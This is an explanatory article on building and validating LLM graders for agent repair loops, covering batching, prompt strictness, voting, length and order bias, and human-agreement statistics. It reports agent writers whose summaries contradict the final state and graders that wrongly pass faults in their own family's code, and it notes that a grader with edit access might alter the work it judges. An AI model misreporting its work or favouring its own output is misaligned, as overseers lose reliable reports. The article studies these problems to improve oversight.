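Many of the faults were visible only in the record, so Gandalf was bound to do badly without it. Even with the record, Gandalf flagged clean versions more often than faulty ones when the fault was that the writer's claims contradicted the final state. Sauron did better on these cases by checking the record against the final state.

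A sensible default is to give the grader the original files and a log of commands and results that the software, rather than the writer, produced. The grader should treat the writer's summary as claims to check. If the writer reports that it emailed the workbook, the grader should look for the sent message. Users of Anthropic's Outcomes can't supply the transcript, so they should avoid criteria about how the writer worked, or rewrite them to require something the grader can open, such as a saved copy of each source.

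The grader should also have read-only access, because a grader that can edit files might change the work it is judging. Gandalf works on a temporary copy for this reason.

### One criterion per call or several

Checking each criterion in a separate call means sending the model the same long record each time. Checking several criteria per call is cheaper, but it sometimes greatly reduced accuracy in RuVerBench. Peng and colleagues tried this with six models on a fifth of the benchmark. On research reports, the effect was modest, from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding records, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with two criteria per call, and every model lost accuracy with four or five, by as much as 35 points.

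Losses that large would leave several models at around 50, the score of a grader that guesses or passes everything. Part of the drop may come from badly formatted answers rather than divided attention, because the researchers' software substitutes a random verdict when it can't read a grader's answer. A developer who batches criteria should check that the grader returns a readable verdict for every one.

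Dücker and colleagues found almost no penalty for grading many criteria in one session. Gandalf scored 0.858 with 64 criteria per session, 0.880 with 16, and 0.870 with 4, while the cost rose from $9.87 to $25.72 and then to $71.85. Sanayei and colleagues group criteria that depend on the same evidence. When they gave each criterion its own session instead, the cost rose by 63% and accuracy fell very slightly.

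The difference probably comes from how the grader gets its evidence. In RuVerBench, the model has the whole record in its prompt and must answer every question from a single reading. Gandalf and Sauron can look up evidence for each criterion. So a grader without tools should judge long records one criterion at a time, while a grader that can search can judge perhaps 16 criteria together. Neither team tested group size on long coding records, so the advice for graders that can search is less certain for code.

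### How strict the prompt should be

Graders tend to be lenient, and one remedy is to tell them to be strict. Peng and colleagues tried a prompt that allowed a pass only when a criterion was explicitly and completely satisfied. On coding records, it raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6 by 9.2 and GLM-5.1 by 4.6. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. The figures only partly support this, since Kimi K2.6 was the strongest of the six models on coding. There were also only about 170 coding criteria, perhaps 30 of them unmet, so a few changed verdicts could explain much of these differences.

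Habibullah and colleagues had far more data, with 570 students in one exam and 1,038 in the other. Their strict prompt told the model to act as a harsh teaching assistant, award the lowest score it could defend, and never give partial credit for code that didn't run. On the first exam, this made 14 of the 17 open models unusable, including three that gave almost every student zero. The leading commercial models became harsher but remained usable. For example, GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 marks out of 35. The two instructions about withholding credit caused the damage, while the word "harsh" made little difference.

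On the second exam, the same prompt improved seven of the 17 models. Most models had been too generous, and the strict wording happened to offset that. A ban on partial credit also contradicts a marking scheme that awards it, so a rubric with yes-or-no criteria might avoid the worst of the collapse. Even so, strict wording raises the grader's threshold, which helps only if the threshold was too low.

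A good grader may well be too strict already. Sanayei and colleagues reviewed all 65 verdicts on which Sauron, using GPT-5.6 Sol, disagreed with people. In 48 of them, Sauron had applied the criterion too strictly, often failing the work over the criterion's literal wording or one minor clause. Only three of the disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

Telling the grader how to read a criterion is more useful. RuVerBench's human labellers followed nine written rules. For example, they had to accept equivalent wording but insist on exact numbers where the criterion gave them. They could not add requirements or treat a stated plan as proof that the agent had carried it out. The standard prompt for grading coding records left out several of these rules, so some of the models' apparent errors may come from having different instructions than the labellers. Copying the rules into a grader's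 prompt is easy, although nobody has measured how much it would help.

### Fixing the interpretation and checking the evidence

If a repair loop starts a new grader in each round, each grader may interpret the rubric differently. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a method designed to prevent this. A model first turns the rubric into a detailed checklist with rules about evidence, and the software locks the checklist so that every text gets the same one. The grader then marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites its evidence, which the software checks against the text where it can. Finally, a statistical step uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human marking scale.

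When GPT-4o-mini graded student essays with a plain prompt, its agreement with human markers was 0.46 on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The statistical step alone raised this to 0.54, and the full method raised it to 0.71. Removing either the locked checklist or the evidence checks from the full method lowered agreement to about 0.68. Both drops are within the margin of error, but similar ones appeared in all three other datasets, so both parts probably help a little.

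A loop with yes-or-no verdicts doesn't need the conversion to a marking scale, but the other two parts are easy to apply. A developer can settle the rubric's wording and interpretation before the first round and keep both fixed until the loop ends. Software can also confirm that every cell, line or quotation the grader cites exists.

A quotation can appear in the cited source without supporting the claim. In the charging-station run, the grader passed a quotation that was on the cited page but contained no loss figure. Sauron uses a separate model call, given only the claim and the cited passage, to check whether the passage supports the claim. Without that call, its F1 fell by 0.03 and its cost fell by about a third. For routine drafts, the saving may be worth the lower F1.

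Adding more machinery doesn't always improve grading. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared a single prompt containing the whole rubric with four more elaborate methods:

- having a model rewrite the rubric
- checking one item at a time and adding up the results
- breaking the rubric into weighted sub-criteria
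- tuning the prompt automatically

Dev and colleagues compared grading methods on student essays, two sets of biology tasks and responses to harmful requests. None of the elaborate methods was consistently better than the single prompt, and they recommend the single prompt as the default.

The headline reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points reflects the choice of model more than the choice of method, because it compares the single prompt on mainstream models with much the same prompt on weaker baseline models. The mainstream models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also old now and did no extended reasoning before answering.

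RULERS also has a model restructure the rubric, yet it beat a plain prompt on student essays. This may be because RULERS adjusted its scores with real human marks, while RAND tuned its weights and prompts on artificial examples. RAND also measured total scores, in which a false pass on one item can cancel a false fail on another. That doesn't help a repair loop, which acts on each verdict. The RAND study is therefore a good reason to distrust rubrics that a model has rewritten or reweighted. It only weakly supports replacing separate verdicts with one overall score. Checking one item at a time did about as well as the single prompt overall, and RAND suggests trying it with small models or long lists.

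### How many votes to take

A model can give different verdicts on the same criterion when asked twice. Developers often deal with this by asking several times and taking the majority. If each vote has probability *p* of being right, and the votes are independent, then for three votes:

> probability that the majority is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking the majority of three votes raises a grader's accuracy on a criterion from 80% to about 90%, but lowers it from 20% to about 10%. Voting reduces random mistakes, but when a model consistently misreads a criterion, more votes make the wrong verdict more likely.

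Both effects appeared in RuVerBench. Most of the benefit came within three to five votes. The gain from five votes was at most 4.3 points on coding records and about 1 point on research reports. But GPT-OSS-120B was 3.6 points worse with nine votes than with one. It was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and its accuracy on those criteria fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five.

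Some graders vary so little between runs that voting corrects almost nothing. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini agreed with itself on 97.2% of criteria over eight runs.

A second model might catch mistakes the first one makes every time. The small overlap between the leading models' errors in RuVerBench suggests this could work, but Peng and colleagues didn't test it, and other results are less encouraging. In *From Atomic to Agentic* (2026), a study of mathematical tasks, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3 agreed with each other on 96% of verdicts, but each matched people on only about 85%. If the verdicts were yes-or-no, both models were wrong together on roughly one verdict in eight, although the study treats their agreement as a sign that its results are robust.

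Rao and Callison-Burch tried a panel of three models from different companies. The panel matched the reference labels 57.1% of the time, compared with 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash alone. One of the three, Llama 3.1 8B, matched only 19.4%, so we can't infer much from this result about a panel of strong models.

For most criteria, a single vote from a well-chosen model is enough. Three votes make sense for essential criteria on long records, where verdicts vary most. If a false pass would do serious harm, the developer can add a second strong model from another company and require both models to pass the work on that criterion. This will catch some faults the first model always misses, but it will also send back more good work, because either model can fail it.

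## Testing the grader for bias

A grader is biased if its mistakes depend on something irrelevant to the rubric, such as which model wrote the work or how long it is. High scores can be mistaken for bias when the work may really be better or the grader may be lenient with everyone.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, show how easily a tester can mistake quality for bias. They had four families of openly available models, all fairly old now, choose between pairs of answers that the same families had written. No model judged its own answers, but it did judge answers from its own family. Here is the share of comparisons that two of the families won, counting a tie as half a win:

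| Answers by | With a grader from the same family | With graders from the other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The table tests whether graders favor their own family by holding the answers fixed and changing the grader. All four families got an advantage from their own grader, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and Qwen and Yi both got 7.6 points. Comparing a grader's scores for its own family with its scores for the others is misleading because the families' answers differ in quality. Qwen's grader gave the other families an average of 46.0%, which is 16 points less than it gave Qwen, while Yi's grader gave the others 50.1%, slightly more than it gave Yi. Qwen looks biased and Yi looks fair in this comparison only because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

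In these comparisons every grader gives the same number of wins, so leniency cancels out. When a grader marks one piece of work at a time, leniency can raise everyone's marks, so the tester has to subtract that too. The raw gap between a grader's marks for its own work and for others' work is very weak evidence of bias. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points above other models' work, while a small Qwen model scored its own 0.90 points below. The paper found that the apparent self-preference disappeared once controls were applied.

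### How often graders pass their own faults

The most relevant study for a repair loop is by Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models from five families each wrote answers and then graded everyone's, one yes-or-no criterion at a time. To measure self-preference, Pombal and colleagues look only at criteria that the work fails:

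> self-preference ratio = false-pass rate on the grader's own work ÷ average false-pass rate on unrelated models' work

"Unrelated" models are those outside the grader's own family. Suppose a grader wrongly passes 30 of 100 unmet criteria in its own work and 20 of 100 in the work of unrelated models. Its ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. A grader that wrongly passes 60 of every 100 unmet criteria, whoever wrote the work, makes far more errors but has a ratio of 1 because it doesn't favour itself.

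The first test used 541 prompts with instructions that software can check, such as a ban on commas. Eleven of the twelve graders had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on just 32 criteria that its own work failed to meet, 7 of which it marked as passed. These results are weak evidence of self-preference on simple instructions.

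The evidence from code is much stronger. Pombal and colleagues took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests and treated each test as a criterion. The grader had to decide whether a program would pass it, presumably by reading the code, since a grader that could run the tests would make few mistakes. Eight of the twelve graders had ratios clearly above 1. These are some of the results:

| Grader | Own failed tests it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests it passed | Ratio | Accuracy on all tests |
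|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 97% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 92% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 77% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 65% |

Using a different model from the writer's family as the grader doesn't remove the bias. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code came from GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's openly available model, as when it came from unrelated models. This matters for Anthropic's Outcomes, where the grader runs on the same model as the writer, and for LangChain users who pick a smaller model from the writer's family to save money.

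The models are about a year old, and newer ones may behave differently. For code, the easiest way to avoid grader bias is to run the tests, because their results don't depend on the grader's judgement.

### A ratio of 20 beside 97% accuracy

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader of code but also had by far the highest ratio. It wrote good programs, so only 337 of its own 5,685 tests failed, and it wrongly passed 128 of those. Those 128 errors were about 0.2% of the roughly 68,000 verdicts it gave across all twelve writers, so even a large bias had little effect on its overall accuracy.

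The ratio is so high mainly because GPT-5 was excellent at finding faults in unrelated models' code. Claude Haiku 4.5 also passed 38% of its own failed tests, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it missed many faults in other models' code too. A developer who chose a grader for its low ratio might pick Llama 4 Scout, which passed most failed tests whoever wrote the code. The relevant number for a repair loop is the grader's false-pass rate on work by that loop's writer. The ratio helps show whether another grader might do better.

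A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to see than a weak model's. A fair test would therefore compare the grader's own mistakes with mistakes from another source that are equally hard to see. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference in this way, as the extra chance that a grader favours its own wrong answer over an equally wrong answer from a similar model.

Pombal and colleagues ran a check like this. On the 209 tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed, GPT-5 was 5.5 times as likely to pass its own code as Claude's. With Qwen 3 235B as the comparison, it was 12.3 times as likely. So part of the original factor of 20 probably came from obvious faults in weaker models' code, but a large gap remained.

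Even this doesn't prove favouritism, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. If GPT-5 misread the problem when writing the program, it may misread it the same way when grading. There is also some evidence of favouritism. Pombal and colleagues asked nine openly available models to guess whether they had written each program. On their own programs, the ratio was 1.88 when they guessed correctly and 0.72 when they didn't.

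The fault gets through the loop either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Telling a grader to be impartial will not correct a misreading. More reasoning may not correct it either. On the checkable instructions, GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low reasoning effort and 1.60 at high effort, a difference well within the margin of error. A grader from another model family might read the problem differently.

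### Medical conversations

Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, the medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. It has no known correct verdicts for new answers, so they used the majority vote of five large models, one from each family, as the reference. Six graders had ratios clearly above 1, with GPT-5 the highest at 1.54, and four had ratios clearly below 1.

To measure the effect on a model's total score, the researchers compared each grader's scores with the reference and subtracted the grader's general leniency. Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 points too many out of 100, the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 10 points. But few people would choose Gemma 3 4B as a grader, because it is very small, agreed with the reference on only 71% of criteria, and marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points, which is more relevant and could still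 change a ranking of leading models.

GPT-5's true ratio may be higher than 1.54, because one of the five models in the reference was GPT-oss-120B, also made by OpenAI. Removing that model raised the ratio to 1.67.

Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals, though the estimate for communication is very uncertain. It was weaker on criteria about following instructions. It was slightly stronger on criteria that penalize a fault, such as "gives outdated advice", which is another small reason to phrase every criterion as something the work should do.

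### What a mixed panel fixes

In a panel of graders from different families, the writer's own model has only one vote. Pombal and colleagues tried a majority vote of five models on the code tests. The ratio fell from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The panel made no clear difference on the checkable instructions, where the ratios were already low.

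Four of the five votes on GPT-5's code came from other model families, so the remaining 4.18 probably has little to do with graders favoring their own family. GPT-5's mistakes seem to be hard for any grader to detect. On criteria that every writer had failed, where a pass is always wrong, the five graders still agreed more often than chance would predict, which means they were making some of the same mistakes.

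Pombal and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of a panel's members matters most and that having more model families helps a little, but their calculation doesn't show this. It averages the members' individual ratios instead of measuring the ratio of the panel's joint verdict, and in that calculation greater accuracy is associated with higher ratios. Choosing accurate members is still sensible.

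An unbalanced panel of graders can worsen the bias. Awuni and colleagues found that when a panel included a grader from the same model family as one of the two writers, 18.5% of results differed from those of a panel balanced between families. A repair loop has only one writer, so the simplest arrangement is to use a strong grader from another company.

### Where same-family preference fails to appear

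Lin, whose study of exam answers showed how much an official answer helps, found no same-family preference. These are the average marks that each family's graders gave, as a percentage of full marks:

| | Answers by GPT-5.6 Luna | Answers by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Luna graders | 87.4 | 88.6 |
| Sonnet graders | 86.1 | 86.4 |

Luna's graders were more generous than Sonnet's to both models' answers. They gave Luna's answers 1.3 points more than Sonnet's graders did, and Sonnet's answers 2.2 points more. If Luna's graders had favoured their own family, the gap would have been larger for Luna's answers.

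Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, got the opposite result with similar models, including Claude Sonnet 5. Eight models answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked in practice. Each model then scored all eight answers to each question, with the models' names removed, and ranked them from best to worst. Every grader ranked its own answers higher than the other graders ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap was almost three places.

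In the same experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other graders did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Terra may simply be a strict marker, because Ansari and colleagues did not adjust these scores for each grader's general leniency. In a second experiment with simulated consultations, they put the graders' scores on a common scale and found that the graders favoured their own work by 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations.

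One possible explanation for the disagreement with Lin is that Lin's graders mostly had an official answer to compare with, while the medical graders had to judge broad qualities such as usefulness. An official answer leaves a grader fewer chances to repeat its own mistake. Repeated mistakes would also help explain the large effect on code. Lin reports the family comparison only for the full rubric, so we don't know whether the bias appears without the official answers.

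Lin's test could also have missed a real bias. It covers one model from each of two families and only 24 questions, and most of the answers were good. Self-preference mainly affects how a grader treats faults, so averaging marks over mostly good answers dilutes it. Despite the ratio of 20, GPT-5's 128 false passes on its own code would raise its average score by only about 2 points out of 100, which a test with 24 questions could easily miss.

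Like Lin's study, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a null result. It compared graders with human raters on the same answers, removed whatever all the graders had in common, and found no preference in any of three model families. The medical study also has a gap. Its check by physicians is unfinished, so when one grader disagrees with the seven others about an answer, nobody yet knows which is right.

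Hiding the writer's name does little to reduce self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with the names visible, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so the graders must be responding to something in the text. Awuni and colleagues found that graders tended to favour text they could predict easily, and that text from a grader's own model family was about twice as predictable per word. Adjusting for predictability removed 61% of the preference for same-family text in their statistical model, though that doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

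### Length

Verbosity bias is a grader's tendency to score longer answers higher when the extra length adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues reported it in a 2023 study of language models as judges. In 2024, researchers introduced a length-controlled score for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a grader picks the better of two answers. According to *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), the method fits a statistical model of the grader's choices and removes the part that depends on length. This brought the benchmark's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes.

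Researchers still adjust scores for response length. *NoeVera* (2026) estimates what each system would have scored if all its responses had been 1,240 words long. The scores moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no ranking changed. However, the adjustment can take away credit that a longer answer deserves for containing more.

Lin's data show how misleading a simple correlation can be. Within a question, longer answers tended to get higher marks, with a typical rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 for each grader. That looks like strong verbosity bias. But a grader that ignores length completely can produce the same figure. Suppose two writers each give three answers to a question, and the grader awards one mark for each correct point:

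| Correct points | Terse writer | Wordy writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 words | 46 words |
| 2 | 40 words | 92 words |
| 3 | 60 words | 138 words |

Across these six answers, the rank correlation between length and marks is 0.72, because making more points takes more words. But the wordy writer uses 2.3 times as many words per point as the other writer, and both average two marks.

Longer answers did not consistently earn higher marks in Lin's experiment either. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were around 520 characters long and GPT-5.6 Luna's around 230, but the two families' average marks were within 1 point of each other. Luna produced both the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the six answer sheets, and the two were nearly the same length. At high reasoning effort, Luna beat Sonnet by 5.5 points with less than half the text.

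This shows that the correlation can arise without bias, but it doesn't rule bias out. If Luna's answers were better, the grader could have raised Sonnet's scores to the same level by rewarding length. No person marked the answers to check whether this happened. A cleaner test would change only the length of the answers.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, came close to this with 50 pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and with no new facts. The score below is the share of pairs in which the grader preferred the padded version minus the share in which it preferred the original:

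| Grader | Preference for padding |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the two negative results are compatible with no preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding, so the two Gemini graders may have been responding partly to a familiar style. In another 25 pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length, and all five graders preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time. All five therefore rewarded useful length, but three also rewarded padding.

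In these tests, models from 2024 and 2025 chose between two answers, so the numbers don't carry over to a current grader with a rubric. Bias probably still varies between models, so a developer has to test the specific grader they use. Human scores are not a perfect standard for that test. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), one Llama model's scores followed essay length less closely than the human raters' scores did.

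Length can also make faults harder to find. Pombal and colleagues found an overall self-preference ratio of 0.9 for the shortest quarter of the graders' own programs and 5.3 for the longest quarter.

### Order and polish

When a grader compares two answers, the order can decide the winner. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, and the graders named a different winner 55% of the time. Random inconsistency alone can't explain this. If a grader picks its preferred answer with probability *p* each time, independently of the order, then:

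> probability of naming different winners = 2p(1 − p)

If a grader has no preference for either position, swapping the order of two answers should reverse its choice on no more than 50% of pairs on average. The worst grader, Gemma 2, reversed itself on 79% of pairs, as would happen if it picked the first answer about 88% of the time. Soumik found almost no order effect in newer models, but that test used identical answers and allowed the grader to call a tie.

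The order of items in a rubric can affect scores even when the grader judges a single artifact and there is no pair to reverse. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that graders prefer score options in certain positions on the list, and that changing the order of the criteria changes the scores. For most models, averaging over a few random orders reduced the error. In a repair loop, averaging is worth trying when the verdict on an essential criterion keeps changing.

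Graders can also be lenient towards work that merely looks good. Soumik gave five graders the same content in plain prose and with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Asking the grader to reason step by step reduced the preference but did not remove it. If the rubric has no criteria about appearance, a developer can strip the formatting from a text before grading it.

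### Running the tests

A developer doesn't have to build all these tests from scratch. RAND, which also published the comparison of grading methods described earlier, has a free tool that Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, describe. It takes a set of sample work and a grader, has a language model alter the samples, and checks whether the verdicts change when they should. The main tests are:

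- rewriting the work so that it clearly breaks the rubric, which should change the verdict
- changing only blank lines, spaces or indentation
- paraphrasing the work
- making it longer or shorter without changing the facts
- grading identical copies several times

A person can accept, edit or reject each altered sample before the grader sees it. This matters because a rewrite that accidentally removes a fact would make a good grader look biased.

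Dev and colleagues tried the tool on four graders from 2024 and 2025. On student essays with marks from 1 to 6, the graders gave the expected mark to only 38% of unchanged copies, compared with 43% of lengthened essays and 48% of shortened ones, so they were unreliable whatever the length. Without the unchanged copies, these errors could have looked like a serious problem with length. On a set of responses about security and public safety, the graders matched the expected verdict on 83% of unchanged copies but only 65% of lengthened ones, which is better evidence of a length effect. Most tests used only about ten samples, so even this is tentative.

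The tool can also alter the record of an agent's work. When Dev and colleagues added faults to 16 such records, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11 and the other three graders caught 14 each. On 16 records altered to meet the rubric, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly rejected 4 and the others wrongly rejected 1 each. People had to correct 14 of the 16 records with added faults before using them in the test, so the test would have been almost useless without human review.

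None of these tests measures self-preference, so a developer has to test for it separately. The test uses outputs from the loop's writer and from an unrelated model of similar ability, with criteria that a person or a program has confirmed are unmet. The developer then compares how often the grader wrongly passes those criteria for each model. About 100 unmet criteria from each model give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-pass rates of 38% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

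## Measuring the grader against human judgement

Bias tests look for patterns in a grader's mistakes. A developer also needs to know how many mistakes the grader makes on their own kind of work. They can find out by having qualified people judge some of the same criteria and counting how often the grader agrees with them.

### Collecting the human verdicts

Suppose a firm uses a repair loop to value hundreds of companies in workbooks like the Costco one, and can pay for 300 human verdicts. It picks 75 workbooks at random from the loop's output, then four criteria at random from each.

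Choosing cases at random matters because a grader's score depends heavily on which ones it gets. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI graders on criteria about which several models had disagreed. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 84% on the easier part of the test and 56% on the harder part. The sample should include first drafts and repaired ones if the grader will grade both. The faults left after a repair are often the ones an earlier grading missed, so a test on first drafts alone may be too easy.

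The sample needs plenty of failures, because a false pass can occur only on an unmet criterion. If the writer rarely fails, the firm can add early drafts or work by a weaker model, though the grader may treat those faults differently. The firm could also plant faults, which Pan and colleagues avoided because artificial faults may not resemble real ones. Planted faults can show whether a grader detects a particular kind of problem, but they are a poor measure of how often it misses real problems.

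Two people who could do the work themselves, in this case financial analysts, then judge every criterion. They get the same rubric and files as the grader but don't see its verdicts or each other's. Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow*, a guide to tuning rubrics for chatbot answers, describes software that hides the AI's grade and reasoning until the person has graded, because they can sway people. Afterwards, the analysts discuss the criteria they disagree on and settle on a verdict for each. The firm should also keep their original verdicts, which show how well people agree.

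The firm uses 25 of the workbooks to adjust the grader's prompt and keeps the other 50 for testing. Without this split, if a developer tries twenty prompts and keeps the best one, its score will be partly due to luck. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools for building AI graders rarely separate the two sets. Once the prompt is final, the grader judges the 200 criteria from the 50 test workbooks. If the firm changes the prompt because of the results, it needs new workbooks for the next test.

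### What 200 verdicts show

Here are the results:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say met | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| People say not met | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

The grader agrees with people on 152 + 30 = 182 of the 200 criteria, so its accuracy is 91%. But it passes 10 of the 40 unmet criteria, a false-pass rate of 25%. It fails 8 of the 160 met criteria, a false-fail rate of 5%. Accuracy is high mainly because four-fifths of the criteria are met and the grader rarely fails those.

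Balanced accuracy gives met and unmet criteria equal weight:

> balanced accuracy = (95% + 75%) ÷ 2 = 85%

Cohen's kappa asks how much better the agreement is than chance. The grader passes 81% of the criteria and people pass 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 0.81 × 0.80 = 64.8% of criteria and both would fail 0.19 × 0.20 = 3.8%, so they would agree 68.6% of the time. Kappa is the actual improvement on chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

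> kappa = (0.91 − 0.686) ÷ (1 − 0.686) ≈ 0.71

A grader that passes everything would have 80% accuracy on this sample. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, and its kappa would be 0 because chance would also produce 80% agreement.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend that measure because it doesn't depend on how many failures the sample contains. The next table applies the same error rates, 5% and 25%, to batches with different shares of unmet criteria:

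| Criteria not met | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 85% | 0.70 | 21% |
| 20% | 91% | 85% | 0.71 | 6% |
| 5% | 94% | 85% | 0.53 | 1% |

As failures become rarer, accuracy rises and kappa eventually falls, even though the grader hasn't changed. This makes it hard to compare kappas across studies. For example, when people checked 160 of RubricEval's labels, 85% agreement gave a kappa of 0.70, about the same as 91% agreement gives here.

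The last column matters most to someone who has just received a pass, and it depends on the writer as much as on the grader. If the writer rarely makes mistakes, most passes are right even when the grader is lax.

Balanced accuracy isn't enough to choose a grader either. Collot and colleagues compare two graders on 1,000 responses, 83 of which contained safety violations. The first missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while the second missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. The second has higher accuracy, but the first has higher balanced accuracy. In a repair loop, the choice depends on whether catching 16 more violations is worth 64 more false alarms, so the developer needs to see both error rates.

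Agreement on a graded scale can mislead, just as plain accuracy can. Microsoft gives full credit when the AI and the person choose the same grade from 1 to 5, and takes off 25 percentage points for each step between them. If people give half the answers a 3 and the other half a 4, a grader that always gives a 3 scores 87.5%, which Microsoft rates as "good".

### How much 40 failures can show

The false-pass rate of 25% comes from only 40 unmet criteria. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for pass/fail results from small samples, runs from about 14% to 40%. Even if the grader had correctly marked all 40 as unmet, its true false-pass rate could be as high as 9%.

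Quadrupling the number of unmet criteria in the sample roughly halves the width of the interval for the false-pass rate. With 40 false passes out of 160, it would run from 19% to 32%. But if a fifth of criteria are unmet, finding 160 of them means labelling about 800. The estimate of the false-fail rate is already much more precise, at 3% to 10%, because the sample contains 160 met criteria.

Looking for faults mainly among the criteria that the grader failed can save labelling, but it undercounts the faults that the grader missed. Suppose the firm labelled all 38 of the grader's fails and only half of its passes. It would find the same 30 correctly caught faults but only about 5 of the 10 missed ones, so the false-pass rate would appear to be 5 out of 35 faults, or 14%. Counting each labelled pass twice brings the estimate back to 25%, but it can't replace the missing information, because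 people can only find false passes by checking passes.

These intervals also assume that every verdict is independent. But one confusing workbook can produce several mistakes, so the firm learns more from checking four criteria in each of 50 workbooks than twelve criteria in each of 17. Rao and Callison-Burch had the same problem when they graded chemistry exams. Each student's answer produced several verdicts, so they reported the improvement they found without running the usual significance test.

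### Correcting a pass rate

Now the firm runs the grader on a new batch of 2,000 criteria and wants to know how many are really met. If a share *t* is met, the grader should pass 95% of those and 25% of the rest:

> grader's pass rate = 0.95 × *t* + 0.25 × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives:

> *t* = (grader's pass rate − 0.25) ÷ (0.95 − 0.25)

On the test sample, the corrected pass rate is (0.81 − 0.25) ÷ 0.70 = 80%. This necessarily matches the human verdicts, because the error rates came from the same 200 criteria. The formula is useful for new work. If the grader passes 67% of a new batch, the corrected rate is (0.67 − 0.25) ÷ 0.70 = 60%.

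Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. The 2025 paper points out that a raw pass rate can be too low as well as too high. With these error rates, the grader's pass rate is too high when fewer than 83% of criteria are met and too low when more are. If 90% were met, the grader would pass only 88%.

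The corrected figure is much less certain than the size of the batch suggests. Treating the grader as perfect would give an interval of about 65% to 69%, which excludes the corrected estimate. The formula Lee and colleagues recommend also allows for uncertainty in the error rates and gives about 50% to 67%. Roughly three-quarters of the variance comes from having only 40 unmet criteria in the test, so labelling more of them would help, while grading more new work would barely change the interval. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing a labelling budget would assign slightly more labels here to unmet criteria than to met ones.

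The correction assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same on the new batch. The overall quality of the work can change, but the grader must still pass 95% of met criteria and 25% of unmet ones. Changing the writer can easily change these rates. GPT-5, for instance, missed far more faults in its own code than in unrelated models' code.

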